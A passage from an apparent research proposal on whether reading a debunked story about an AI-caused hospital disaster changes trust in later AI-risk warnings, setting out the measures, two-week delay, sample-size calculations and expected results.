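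Half of the participants should read the second text in the same session and half two weeks later. Hoes and colleagues found that the effects of their posts disappeared within a week. If participants regain trust that quickly but still partly believe the debunked story, it could weaken a warning they read the same day but strengthen one they read two weeks later.

Afterwards, participants should answer separate questions on whether the hospital event happened, whether such an event could happen, how likely AI agents are to cause a serious disaster within ten years (from 0% to 100%), and whether the government should inspect such systems. The first answer shows whether they accepted the correction. They should also rate their trust in the person who gave the warning and in others who warn about AI. Finally, they should judge several true reports about AI and an equal number of false ones,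 so that researchers can tell whether participants became better at judging reports or just more doubtful of them.

Estimates of AI risk vary widely, so a standard deviation of 30 points is a sensible assumption. Each group would then need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/3)², or 1,570 people, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, like the one between 50% and 53% in the example. Researchers could also ask for the same estimate a week before the experiment and adjust for it. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, this would cut the number needed by about half, to 800.

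Six groups of 800 at each of the two delays make 9,600 people. If a quarter of the two-week participants failed to return, researchers would have to recruit about 11,200, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their experiments on AI headlines. Groups of 800 would give each comparison a margin of error of about 2 points, so even a result close to zero would be informative.

Judging by research on corrections, groups B and E would probably score within a few points of each other, and the person who told the false story would lose the most trust.
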